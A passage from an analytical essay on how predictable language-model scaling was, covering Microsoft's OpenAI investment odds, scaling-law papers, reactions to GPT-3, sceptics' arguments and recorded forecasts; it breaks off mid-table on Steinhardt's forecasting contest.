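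The dated documents are stronger evidence that Microsoft feared Google than that it believed in scaling. The public part of Scott's email concerns BERT and infrastructure, though much of the email is redacted and he may have discussed GPT-2 there. When Microsoft refused in 2018, nobody at Azure could say what the company would gain from OpenAI's research, but by the time of his 2019 email Scott could name two Google products that language models had already improved.

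### The odds Microsoft needed

Suppose that success would have paid Microsoft $20 billion after seven years, with the cap preventing it from earning more, and that failure would have paid nothing. If Microsoft invests *I*, requires a yearly return *r*, and receives *V* after *T* years if the project succeeds, it breaks even when the chance of success is:

$$p = \frac{I\,(1+r)^{T}}{V}$$

To return 20% a year, $1 billion has to grow to $3.58 billion in seven years. That is 18% of a $20 billion payoff, so Microsoft needed an 18% chance of success.

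| Required return | Chance needed if success takes 7 years | If it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10% | 13% |
| 20% a year | 18% | 31% |

An 18% chance of success is high for a start-up investment. Only 6% of venture-funded American start-ups had returned more than five times the investment, and success here means returning twenty times. An executive who started from that 6% needed strong evidence from GPT-2, or strong confidence in OpenAI's researchers, to estimate the chance at 18%.

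But the formula leaves out benefits that Microsoft could expect even if OpenAI never made a profit. OpenAI agreed to use Azure, so part of the cash would come back as cloud purchases, as Fortune (2019) noted. If Microsoft got back $400 million more than those services cost it to provide, its real investment was $600 million, and the required chance at 20% a year falls to 11%. Microsoft also received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Hood wrote that Azure revenue would far exceed the capped return if OpenAI succeeded. However, Nadella later testified that Microsoft had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire.

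Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI in total, and OpenAI later valued Microsoft's whole stake at roughly $135 billion. In court in 2026, Nadella said that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). He also said that the return could just as easily have been zero. The second remark is more useful for judging the decision, because the stake's later value can't show whether 18% was a reasonable estimate in July 2019.

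### Baidu's projection

Two months after the deal, three Baidu researchers published a projection that made much better language models look almost out of reach. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) used the power laws that Baidu had measured in 2017 to calculate the data and model size needed to reach a target accuracy on each task. The targets required 33 to 971 times more data and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. The researchers wrote that training would take "decades to centuries on current systems".

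| Task | More data | Larger model | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |
| Speech recognition | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Translation | 750 times | 90 times | 44 years |
| Language modelling, by word | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Language modelling, by character | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |

The people who had measured the scaling curves most carefully believed that scaling worked but expected major gains in language to be distant and expensive. Their arithmetic was sound, though several of their assumptions made those gains look further away than they were.

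The targets for language were close to the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on English text. A product doesn't need to predict text that well, and GPT-2 had already shown some zero-shot ability without coming near that limit.

The times in the table are for a single chip, similar to Nvidia's V100. The same paper describes how to spread a more efficient version of the word-level model over 2,048 chips and finish one pass in about a week. Cloud companies rented out V100s for about $3 an hour, so the pass, at roughly 354,000 chip-hours, would have cost a little over $1 million. A reader who saw only the 84 years would have given up on a project that Google or Microsoft could easily afford. By the same calculation, the character-level model would have cost about $250 million.

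Hestness and colleagues also assumed the models would be recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which they still called the best for modelling words. These networks must finish each step before starting the next, and the researchers warned that the networks would use chips inefficiently and need far more memory. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs much better. GPT-2 and BERT, both already public, were Transformers.

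The projected sizes held up better. The paper called for language models with 24 billion to 146 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

### Predicting loss from small models

Also in September 2019, researchers led by Jonathan Rosenfeld at MIT tested whether cheap experiments could predict the results of more expensive ones. The core of the formula in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) is:

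$$L(N,D) \approx a\,D^{-\alpha} + b\,N^{-\beta} + c$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data. The first term is the loss from too little data, the second is the loss from too small a model, and *c* is the loss that remains however large both become. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each dataset. When they fitted the formula only to image models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, it predicted the errors of the larger models to within 4.5% on average. In a similar test on Wikipedia text, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average.

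This was useful to anyone planning a pilot, but only for predicting loss. The largest language model in the study had 41 million parameters, about a third as many as GPT-1, so it was still far from a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

OpenAI covered a much wider range in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found three power laws:

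$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

*N* excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions. *C* is compute in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law holds when nothing else limits the model. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%, ten times the data by 20%, and ten times the compute, if allocated well, by 11%. The compute law held as compute increased by a factor of about a hundred million, with no sign of departing from the trend at the upper end.

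The details of the design hardly mattered, and a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The choice between an LSTM and a Transformer had a larger effect. When Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text, the LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as the Transformers but did worse on later ones, where a model has more earlier text to draw on. Baidu's comparison in 2017 had suggested that a new architecture would make little difference to how fast loss fell with data. Kaplan and colleagues found a faster fall, with an exponent of 0.095 compared with Baidu's 0.066 for words, but the two groups used different text, so the Transformer may not explain the whole difference.

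### How to spend the compute

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. They fitted the loss during training with two terms, one for model size and one for the number of training steps *S*:

$$L(N,S)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077}+\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Ten times as many training steps removes 83% of the loss term that depends on steps, while ten times the parameters removes only 16% of the term that depends on model size. The steps term therefore soon becomes small, and after that only a larger model helps much. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach, and using the compute this saved to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times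 as much data.

This advice, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits with leading to models such as GPT-3, was wrong about the proportions. In 2022 DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They confirmed this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on far less text with about the same compute. Hoffmann's team partly blamed the schedule Kaplan's team had used to adjust the parameters during training. The schedule was meant for long runs and made training on less data look less effective than it was.

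DeepMind fitted a formula with the same three terms as Rosenfeld's, including the floor. The correction strengthened the case for scaling, since developers could reach a lower loss for the same money than by following Kaplan's advice. It also meant that they would need much more text.

Kaplan and colleagues warned in the 2020 paper that their scaling trends could not continue indefinitely. If developers followed the paper's advice, training data would grow so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two laws met at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers suggested that Transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point. GPT-3 used roughly a third of that compute. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws and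 did not yet know whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks.

### Signs of levelling off

Other companies had already trained larger models than GPT-2, and their results on useful tasks were harder to interpret. Nvidia's Megatron-LM had 8.3 billion parameters. In February 2020, seven months after the OpenAI deal, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion and was the largest language model of its kind then published. Microsoft's own researchers had trained it, so Gates's plan to do the work in-house had not been hopeless.

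All the models below took the LAMBADA test.

| Model | Parameters | Last words right |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the GPT-2 paper | 117 million | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 63.2% |
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 66.5% |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 68.0% |

The thirteenfold increase up to GPT-2 had added 17 points, and the next elevenfold increase added fewer than five. In April 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted in *Experience Grounds Language* that the last doubling had added only 1.5 points. They argued that the way forward was to give models experience of the physical and social world, rather than ever larger computers and datasets.

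Two Google models gave more encouraging evidence. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model released in October 2019, scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks on which people scored 89.8. But it needed further training on labelled examples, and its near-human score left little room for a larger model to show an improvement. Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, followed in January 2020. Google tested versions with different losses and found that the better a version predicted text, the more often people judged its replies sensible and specific. This was direct evidence that lower loss could improve a product, at least in conversation.

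The LAMBADA results were also weaker evidence of a plateau than they appeared. Different companies had trained the models on different text and for different lengths of time. The GPT-2 paper had described a problem with the test. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could reasonably have come next but could not have ended the sentence, and the test did not indicate that the sentence had to end there. When the team filtered out common words that rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 63.2%, a larger gain than the one that accompanied the elevenfold increase in size from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG.

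## 2020 to 2022: how researchers read GPT-3 before ChatGPT

On May 28, 2020, OpenAI published its results for GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG. Scores on at least one well-known test had seemed to be levelling off, and GPT-3 showed what another tenfold increase in parameters would do. Until ChatGPT came out two and a half years later, well-informed people drew opposite conclusions from these results, and both sides could cite numbers from OpenAI's paper.

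### What OpenAI built and measured

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. The team trained each model on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's, and Microsoft supplied the computers. A bug in the program for removing test questions from the training text left some of them in, and even with Microsoft's support the team could not afford to retrain the model. They rescored GPT-3 on the questions that had not leaked and usually found little difference.

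The tests relied mainly on few-shot learning. For translation, the team put 64 French sentences and their English translations into the model's input, added a new French sentence, and let the model continue the text. Training was already over, so the examples did not change its parameters.

| Task | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
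| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Questions about a passage | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

Size does not explain all of these gains. GPT-2 was trained on very little French, while 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English. Brown and colleagues also suspected that there were better French translation systems than the one they compared GPT-3 with.

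The most striking result was in arithmetic. The team asked each model 2,000 questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" after showing it 50 solved examples.

| Parameters | Two-digit additions right |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 100% |

A laboratory that stopped at 6.7 billion parameters would have concluded that language models could barely add. GPT-3 answered 80.2% of three-digit addition problems correctly, while the 13-billion-parameter model answered less than 10%. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers.

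Other abilities hardly improved. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, at judging whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models scored at chance, and GPT-3 did clearly better in only one of the three rounds. None of the models could restore a word spelled backwards. Brown and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

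### Support for both sides in one paper

A month before the GPT-3 paper, Bisk and his colleagues argued from the small gains on LAMBADA that expanding hardware and data was not the way forward. Brown and his colleagues replied in the GPT-3 paper that the path was "still promising". The elevenfold increase in size from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG had added fewer than five points on LAMBADA, but the tenfold increase from Turing-NLG to GPT-3 added eight.

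Few-shot examples added another ten points by showing the model that the answer had to be the last word of the sentence, which removed the ambiguity the GPT-2 team had noticed. With examples, even a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. The apparent plateau had therefore come partly from how researchers posed the task.

The loss results also supported scaling. Loss kept following a power law, with little or no deviation, as compute grew about a hundredfold beyond the range that Kaplan and his colleagues had measured.

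In the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues, who included Sutskever and Amodei, wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They thought developers would probably have to add something else, such as goals learned from human feedback, reinforcement learning or training on images.

Some results could support either side. On SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tasks that Google's T5 had nearly mastered, GPT-3 scored 71.8, the large version of BERT 69.0 and the best system 89.0. A sceptic could point out that BERT came within three points of GPT-3 with about a five-hundredth of the parameters. An optimist could answer that BERT had trained on 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 was given 32 for each task. A company with plenty of labelled data still had good reason to choose a smaller model, but GPT-3 could attempt tasks for which nobody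 had collected any.

### Gwern's case for scaling

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, introduced his commentary on GPT-3 in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020). The commentary grew into *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that became one of the best-known defences of the hypothesis. He has since revised the essay, which makes it a less reliable record of his views in 2020.

Gwern argued that a model can keep lowering its loss only by learning harder and harder things. It first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together, until only difficult cases remain. To predict whether a story will say "he" or "she", the model has to remember who is in it. He estimated that getting this right instead of guessing lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Reasoning errors are rarer still, so a tiny improvement in loss may reflect a large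 improvement in ability.

He admitted that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, because a model might need more text than exists or might use all its capacity to memorise facts. After GPT-3, he was persuaded that these obstacles hadn't appeared at an affordable scale. He expected models with trillions of parameters to be possible for perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

GPT-3 surprised Gwern, one of the strongest advocates of scaling. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and only months earlier Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG had led him to think the scaling curves "had started to bend". He knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear at its size.

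Yet Gwern also wrote that the progress of the previous decade looked "unsurprising and easily predicted" if one had listened to the right people, among them Sutskever, Amodei and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1998 Moravec did predict that computers cheap enough for AI researchers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. But that forecast was about hardware and gave no reason to prefer language models. An observer also had to know in advance who the right people were, and in 2017 Sutskever had been wrong about robotics and adversarial examples. Gwern had recorded his own surprise, but when he called the progress easy to predict, he made the kind of judgment that hindsight bias produces.

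Gwern also mixed units when he wrote in his essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second in natural units, which are 1.44 times as large. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was about 25%. He estimated that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss by a further 30% or so, and asked what abilities that would bring. That drop would be about as large as the corrected one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The correction strengthens his case, because GPT-3 had gained all its new abilities with a smaller drop in loss than he thought.

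### Nostalgebraist's disappointment

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) knew GPT-2 well and had built a chatbot with it. In a review written days after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, nostalgebraist called the model "just a bigger GPT-2" and the paper disappointing. The blogger considered transformers a real advance, but saw GPT-3 as a known design at a larger size that did no more than reasonably well on SuperGLUE.

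A commenter asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters, and wrote that without a clear prediction the review could only be hindsight bias. Nostalgebraist answered that better text prediction and better scores on useful tasks were simple extrapolations from GPT-2, Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG, and that models trained on labelled examples could be expected to stay ahead on most tasks.

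That answer was reasonable, but it came after the result, so it can't show what nostalgebraist expected beforehand. The commenter had no earlier prediction to show either, and said that nobody could have predicted how scores on individual tasks would change with size. Public evidence made it easy to foresee an average improvement, but not the jump in arithmetic.

They also disagreed about the graphs. The commenter saw sudden jumps on several tasks and took this as a sign that a larger model might make similar jumps on tasks GPT-3 still did badly. Nostalgebraist thought some of those graphs showed random variation and others showed curves that had flattened well below the scores of specially trained models. Both readings were possible because OpenAI had trained only eight sizes, with none between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

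Nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), gave a fuller argument the next year in the draft *larger language models may disappoint you*. Nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but disagreed about how fast models would improve. If each noticeable gain in intelligence needed a vast increase in compute, the perfect predictor did not matter in practice. Nostalgebraist thought larger models mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

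Much of the draft is about how to measure GPT-3's abilities. GPT-3's score on a task depends on both its ability to do the task and its ability to infer what the person wants. Examples in the input might show it what the person wants without teaching it the task. For instance, 64 sentences are too few to learn French from, so GPT-3 must have learned it during training. The draft cites experiments by another writer, janus, in which a model given no examples often failed because it did not attempt a translation. A larger model might therefore score better partly because it is better at inferring what the tester wants.

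Gwern had used a different measure, counting how many samples he had to read to find a good one. With GPT-2 he read 50 to 100 poems for each one he kept, and with GPT-3 about five. The draft replied that such counts don't show what kind of mistake remains. It described a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore is killed but later appears alive in the hospital wing. The summary then turns into a cheerful film review. Nostalgebraist expected GPT-4 to make the same kind of mistake slightly less often.

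The draft also predicted that future models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The prediction about reasoning was badly wrong. In July 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and later models have solved open research problems. By then developers had done much more than make the models larger, including training them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so these results don't show that scaling GPT-3 alone would have produced the same abilities. But an investor who relied on the draft would still have missed a very valuable technology.

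Nostalgebraist added notes correcting several points before publishing the draft in November 2021. In one, nostalgebraist conceded that researchers had found a better way to extract knowledge from GPT models, which made them competitive with BERT models of similar size. Another cited early results from a large set of tests in which some abilities improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Researchers later argued at length over whether such emergent abilities were real.

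### The wider reception

Few people outside OpenAI could use GPT-3 at first. When more gained access in the summer of 2020, they began sharing the poems, jokes and working computer code it produced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to lower expectations, calling the hype "way too much" and GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse" of what AI would do (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020).

More formal assessments treated the results as important. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, described GPT-3's behaviour as surprising and noted that few-shot learning had been mostly absent from GPT-2. Participants at an October 2020 workshop found it remarkable that these abilities came "merely from scaling", according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.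 OpenAI helped organise the workshop, so the participants may have been more enthusiastic than the field as a whole.

In an update dated October 26, 2020, Gwern noted that no model released in the five months since GPT-3 had exceeded even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. He thought that Google had the hardware, money and people to compete, but that it did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. Large models take months to plan and train, so a five-month gap is only weak evidence of disbelief.

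### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Sceptics had several reasons to doubt that larger models would be worth the money, and later evidence supported some of these reasons much more than others.

The scaling laws implied diminishing returns in loss, and until GPT-3 the LAMBADA scores suggested that useful abilities might also be levelling off. In 2022 the Chinchilla results showed that GPT-3 had been trained on far too little text for its size, so part of what looked like a limit of scale came from dividing the compute budget poorly between model size and training text. The sceptics were right that each step would cost much more than the last, but they had less reason to conclude that the next step would not be worth the money.

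Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues examined 1,058 research papers for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (July 2020). They wrote that making a model *k* times better requires at least *k*⁴ times the compute in theory, and often more in practice. They projected that lowering the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion, and concluded that progress along current lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

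It was reasonable to worry about such steep curves, and training did become much more expensive. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. However, companies were willing to pay, and researchers found ways to reach the same performance with less compute. In May 2020, two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown, had already reported that the compute needed to match a well-known image network from 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Thompson and colleagues had named more efficient methods as a way to avoid the rising costs, so their forecast was conditional.

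Their ImageNet target was also a poor guide to the cost of progress. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the test images were labelled wrongly, so a model that recognised every image correctly would miss the 5% error target. The language targets in Baidu's 2019 projection had a similar problem. In both cases the last improvements looked impossibly expensive but were not necessary for a useful product.

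**Low loss did not guarantee usefulness.** GPT-3 was trained to continue text, which isn't the same as helping someone. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made this point in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. In one of their tests, a person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death. In March 2022, Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were only observed trends, which might stop, and that the quantities they predicted did not measure real comprehension.

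OpenAI's work had just confirmed part of this criticism. In January 2022 the company described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further on human examples and ratings. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For following instructions, better training had helped more than making the model a hundred times larger.

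The sceptics were right that a low loss did not make a good product, but this extra training, the missing step, took little compute. The largest InstructGPT model needed about 60 petaflop-days of it, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed. Brown and colleagues had suggested learning from human feedback in the GPT-3 paper, so an investor in 2020 could have known that it was a plausible remedy, though not how well it would work.

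Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (July 2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's messages. When the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what the words refer to.

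The argument explains why fluent text can mislead people about what a model understands. But Bender and Koller also made the testable claim that no model trained purely on text could do sums like "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 had failed to complete. GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition had appeared a few weeks before their paper. They could still have answered that adding correctly is not the same as understanding numbers. That defence protects their philosophical claim but makes it much less useful to an investor, since customers pay for correct answers.

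In October 2020 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared building intelligent machines by scaling up language models to trying to reach the moon with high-flying aeroplanes. In a January 2022 podcast he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed that no text explained this. When asked what would happen to the object, later chatbots answered easily. LeCun had long argued, as OpenAI did, that machines should learn mostly from unlabelled data, but he doubted that text was the right data.

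Developers later trained language models on images and human feedback, as several sceptics had recommended, so the success of these models is weak evidence that text alone would have been enough. It is stronger evidence against a conclusion many readers drew from the criticism, that money spent on larger language models would be wasted.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

By May 2022, Gwern thought researchers' attitudes had changed completely. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he recalled that they had first mocked GPT-3 as a waste of money, that within half a year they were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along", and that by 2022 they dismissed better results from larger models as boringly obvious. The reactions he described closely resemble the bias that Slovic and Fischhoff found among people who read scientific findings. But Gwern had been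 arguing with these critics for two years and named none who had changed their story, so his account doesn't show how common such reversals were.

A survey from the same months gives better evidence. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022. The survey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the community they thought would agree.

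One statement was that scaled-up versions of existing methods, using the computers and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of the 327 qualifying respondents agreed, but on average they had predicted that 47% would. This overestimate may be why both sides felt outnumbered. Critics complained that scaling had taken over the field, while Gwern called it "still a minority paradigm".

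The statement that 17% agreed with covered practically every important problem and ruled out any new method, so the other 83% did not necessarily expect scaling to fail. Brown and colleagues might have rejected the statement, since they expected pure prediction to reach its limits. A researcher could reject it and still think that a model ten times larger would be worth billions of dollars. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. On Bender and Koller's question, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some meaningful sense.

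The sample had limits too. Respondents had to have published at least two papers in the previous three years at the main language-research conferences and journals, which left out many engineers who built large models and published elsewhere or not at all. The 327 respondents were volunteers, made up about 5% of those eligible, and came disproportionately from the United States. In a random sample of that size, chance would shift the 17% by about four points in either direction, far too little to explain the gap between 17% and 47%, but bias from who chose to answer could be larger than that.

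The survey is most useful here as a dated record of opinion. Five months before ChatGPT, most specialists who answered rejected the strongest version of the scaling hypothesis, so anyone who now remembers a consensus in its favour is probably remembering a later one.

### What investors expected before and after ChatGPT

In 2022 OpenAI aimed for $100 million in revenue. This was a large sum for a laboratory that had earned almost nothing three years earlier, but small compared with the billions Microsoft was investing. But Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had expected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022 and a loss of about $545 million.

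ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and had a million users within five days. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that Microsoft, while agreeing in January 2023 to invest a further $10 billion, projected a return of $92 billion on its total investment of roughly $13 billion. That projection was for Microsoft's total return over many years, while OpenAI's goal was for near-term revenue. Fortune also reported that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's earnings would end at a profit of $92 billion, so the projection may describe the most Microsoft could earn under the agreement rather than what it thought likely.

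The break-even formula for the 2019 deal roughly shows how much Microsoft's confidence had to rise. If $13 billion returns $92 billion after seven years, and Microsoft requires 20% a year, the investment breaks even at a 51% chance of success. The first $1 billion, with an assumed payoff of $20 billion, broke even at 18%. By Bayes' rule, moving from 18% to 51% takes evidence that is about five times as likely if the investment will succeed as if it will fail. Weaker evidence was enough if some of Microsoft's money came back as payments for Azure.

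Microsoft probably had evidence that strong. ChatGPT's rapid growth was new information about demand, which no scaling curve had measured. Microsoft also had information that the public lacked. Bill Gates, who had opposed the 2019 deal, later wrote that in September 2022 he watched an OpenAI model correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced school biology exam. The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. Newspapers reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was discussing a further investment. At least part of its change of mind therefore came before ChatGPT, and hindsight bias isn't needed to explain the rest.

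ChatGPT revealed much less about scale. OpenAI built it from a descendant of GPT-3 that had finished training months earlier, using a method much like InstructGPT's, which was already public. Its main novelty was a free, convenient website. In 2022 Gwern had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give ordinary users direct access to such models. He later wrote that this was his most important wrong prediction, and that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a slightly improved InstructGPT with a better interface would become.

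Somebody who became more optimistic about language models in January 2023 was therefore responding sensibly to new evidence about customers, but it is a mistake to assume that the GPT-3 paper already contained this evidence in May 2020. Readers then could see that loss was still falling predictably and that some abilities had improved suddenly, but they had no way to know that a hundred million people would want to use such a model.

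## 2021 to 2026: forecasts written down before the results

Most of the people who argued over how predictable GPT-3 had been had not written down a prediction before they saw it. A recorded forecast helps to settle such arguments because memory can't alter it, and if it is a number, anyone can later calculate how wrong it was. A common measure is the Brier score:

$$(p-o)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe.

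Contests and surveys have a further advantage over old memos, which is that the organisers keep everyone's answers, including the wrong ones.

Nearly all the forecasts below date from after GPT-3, so they don't directly show what people expected in 2018. But forecasters in 2021 and 2022 could read the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper. If they still found it hard to predict what would happen in the next year or two, those developments can hardly have been obvious to people in 2018, who had neither.

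### Extrapolating GPT-3's scores

At least two people extended the trends in the GPT-3 paper within months of its publication. The simpler attempt, *Predictions for GPT-N*, compared scores on 63 tests with the sizes of OpenAI's eight models, mostly by eye. Scores seemed to be levelling off on about half the tests, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene.

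*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used a more careful method. It plotted the eight models' test scores against their loss instead of their size, then used Kaplan's scaling laws to estimate the size, data and compute needed to lower the loss further. OpenAI had trained all eight on the same amount of text, which was far more than the optimal amount for the small ones under Kaplan's laws. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a plot of scores against size would understate how much a larger, properly trained model could gain. The method assumes that two models with the same loss do about equally well on the tests, however they reached it.

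The plots covered 11 categories of test, on a scale from random guessing to the best possible score. Finnveden extended them with both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousandfold increase in compute, or about $1 billion at 2020 prices. A hundredfold increase would probably not be enough. Finnveden thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, and that cheaper chips and better methods could bring the price of that increase down to $1–10 billion within ten years.

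GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 65 times that of GPT-3. That much compute would have cost about $83 million at the prices Finnveden assumed. OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on four of the tests in the extrapolation.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC) | 51.5% | 96.3% | Above |
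| Endings to everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 79.3% | 95.3% | On it |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 77.7% | 87.5% | Below |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 36.5 | 80.9 | Below |

Finnveden posted a comparison in May 2023 in which GPT-4 was, on average, on the trend. That is impressive for a method that needed only published data and a few days' work. But it wasn't a pure test of the 2020 forecast, because Finnveden had since added a 2022 Google model to the trend lines and replaced Kaplan's scaling laws with the Chinchilla ones, which predict faster progress for the same compute.

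The extrapolation by eye did worse. HellaSwag had not levelled off, since GPT-4 made less than a quarter as many errors as GPT-3. LAMBADA fitted the prediction better, since Google's PaLM, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, raised the few-shot score only from 86.4% to 89.7%. But another test on the "levelling off" list was judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and there PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 had not. A commenter on *Predictions for GPT-N* had suggested that some of the flat tasks might improve suddenly at a larger model size, as arithmetic had.

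Another commenter there predicted that Nvidia, Amazon, Google or another large company would release a model with more than a trillion parameters before the end of 2020. The commenter declined to bet on part of this when asked. No such model appeared that year. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested forecasts based on compute against the results of past models. It found that, over a longer period, average scores have followed compute fairly well and scores on single tests less well.

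### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. One test was MATH, a set of high-school math competition problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects.

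| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
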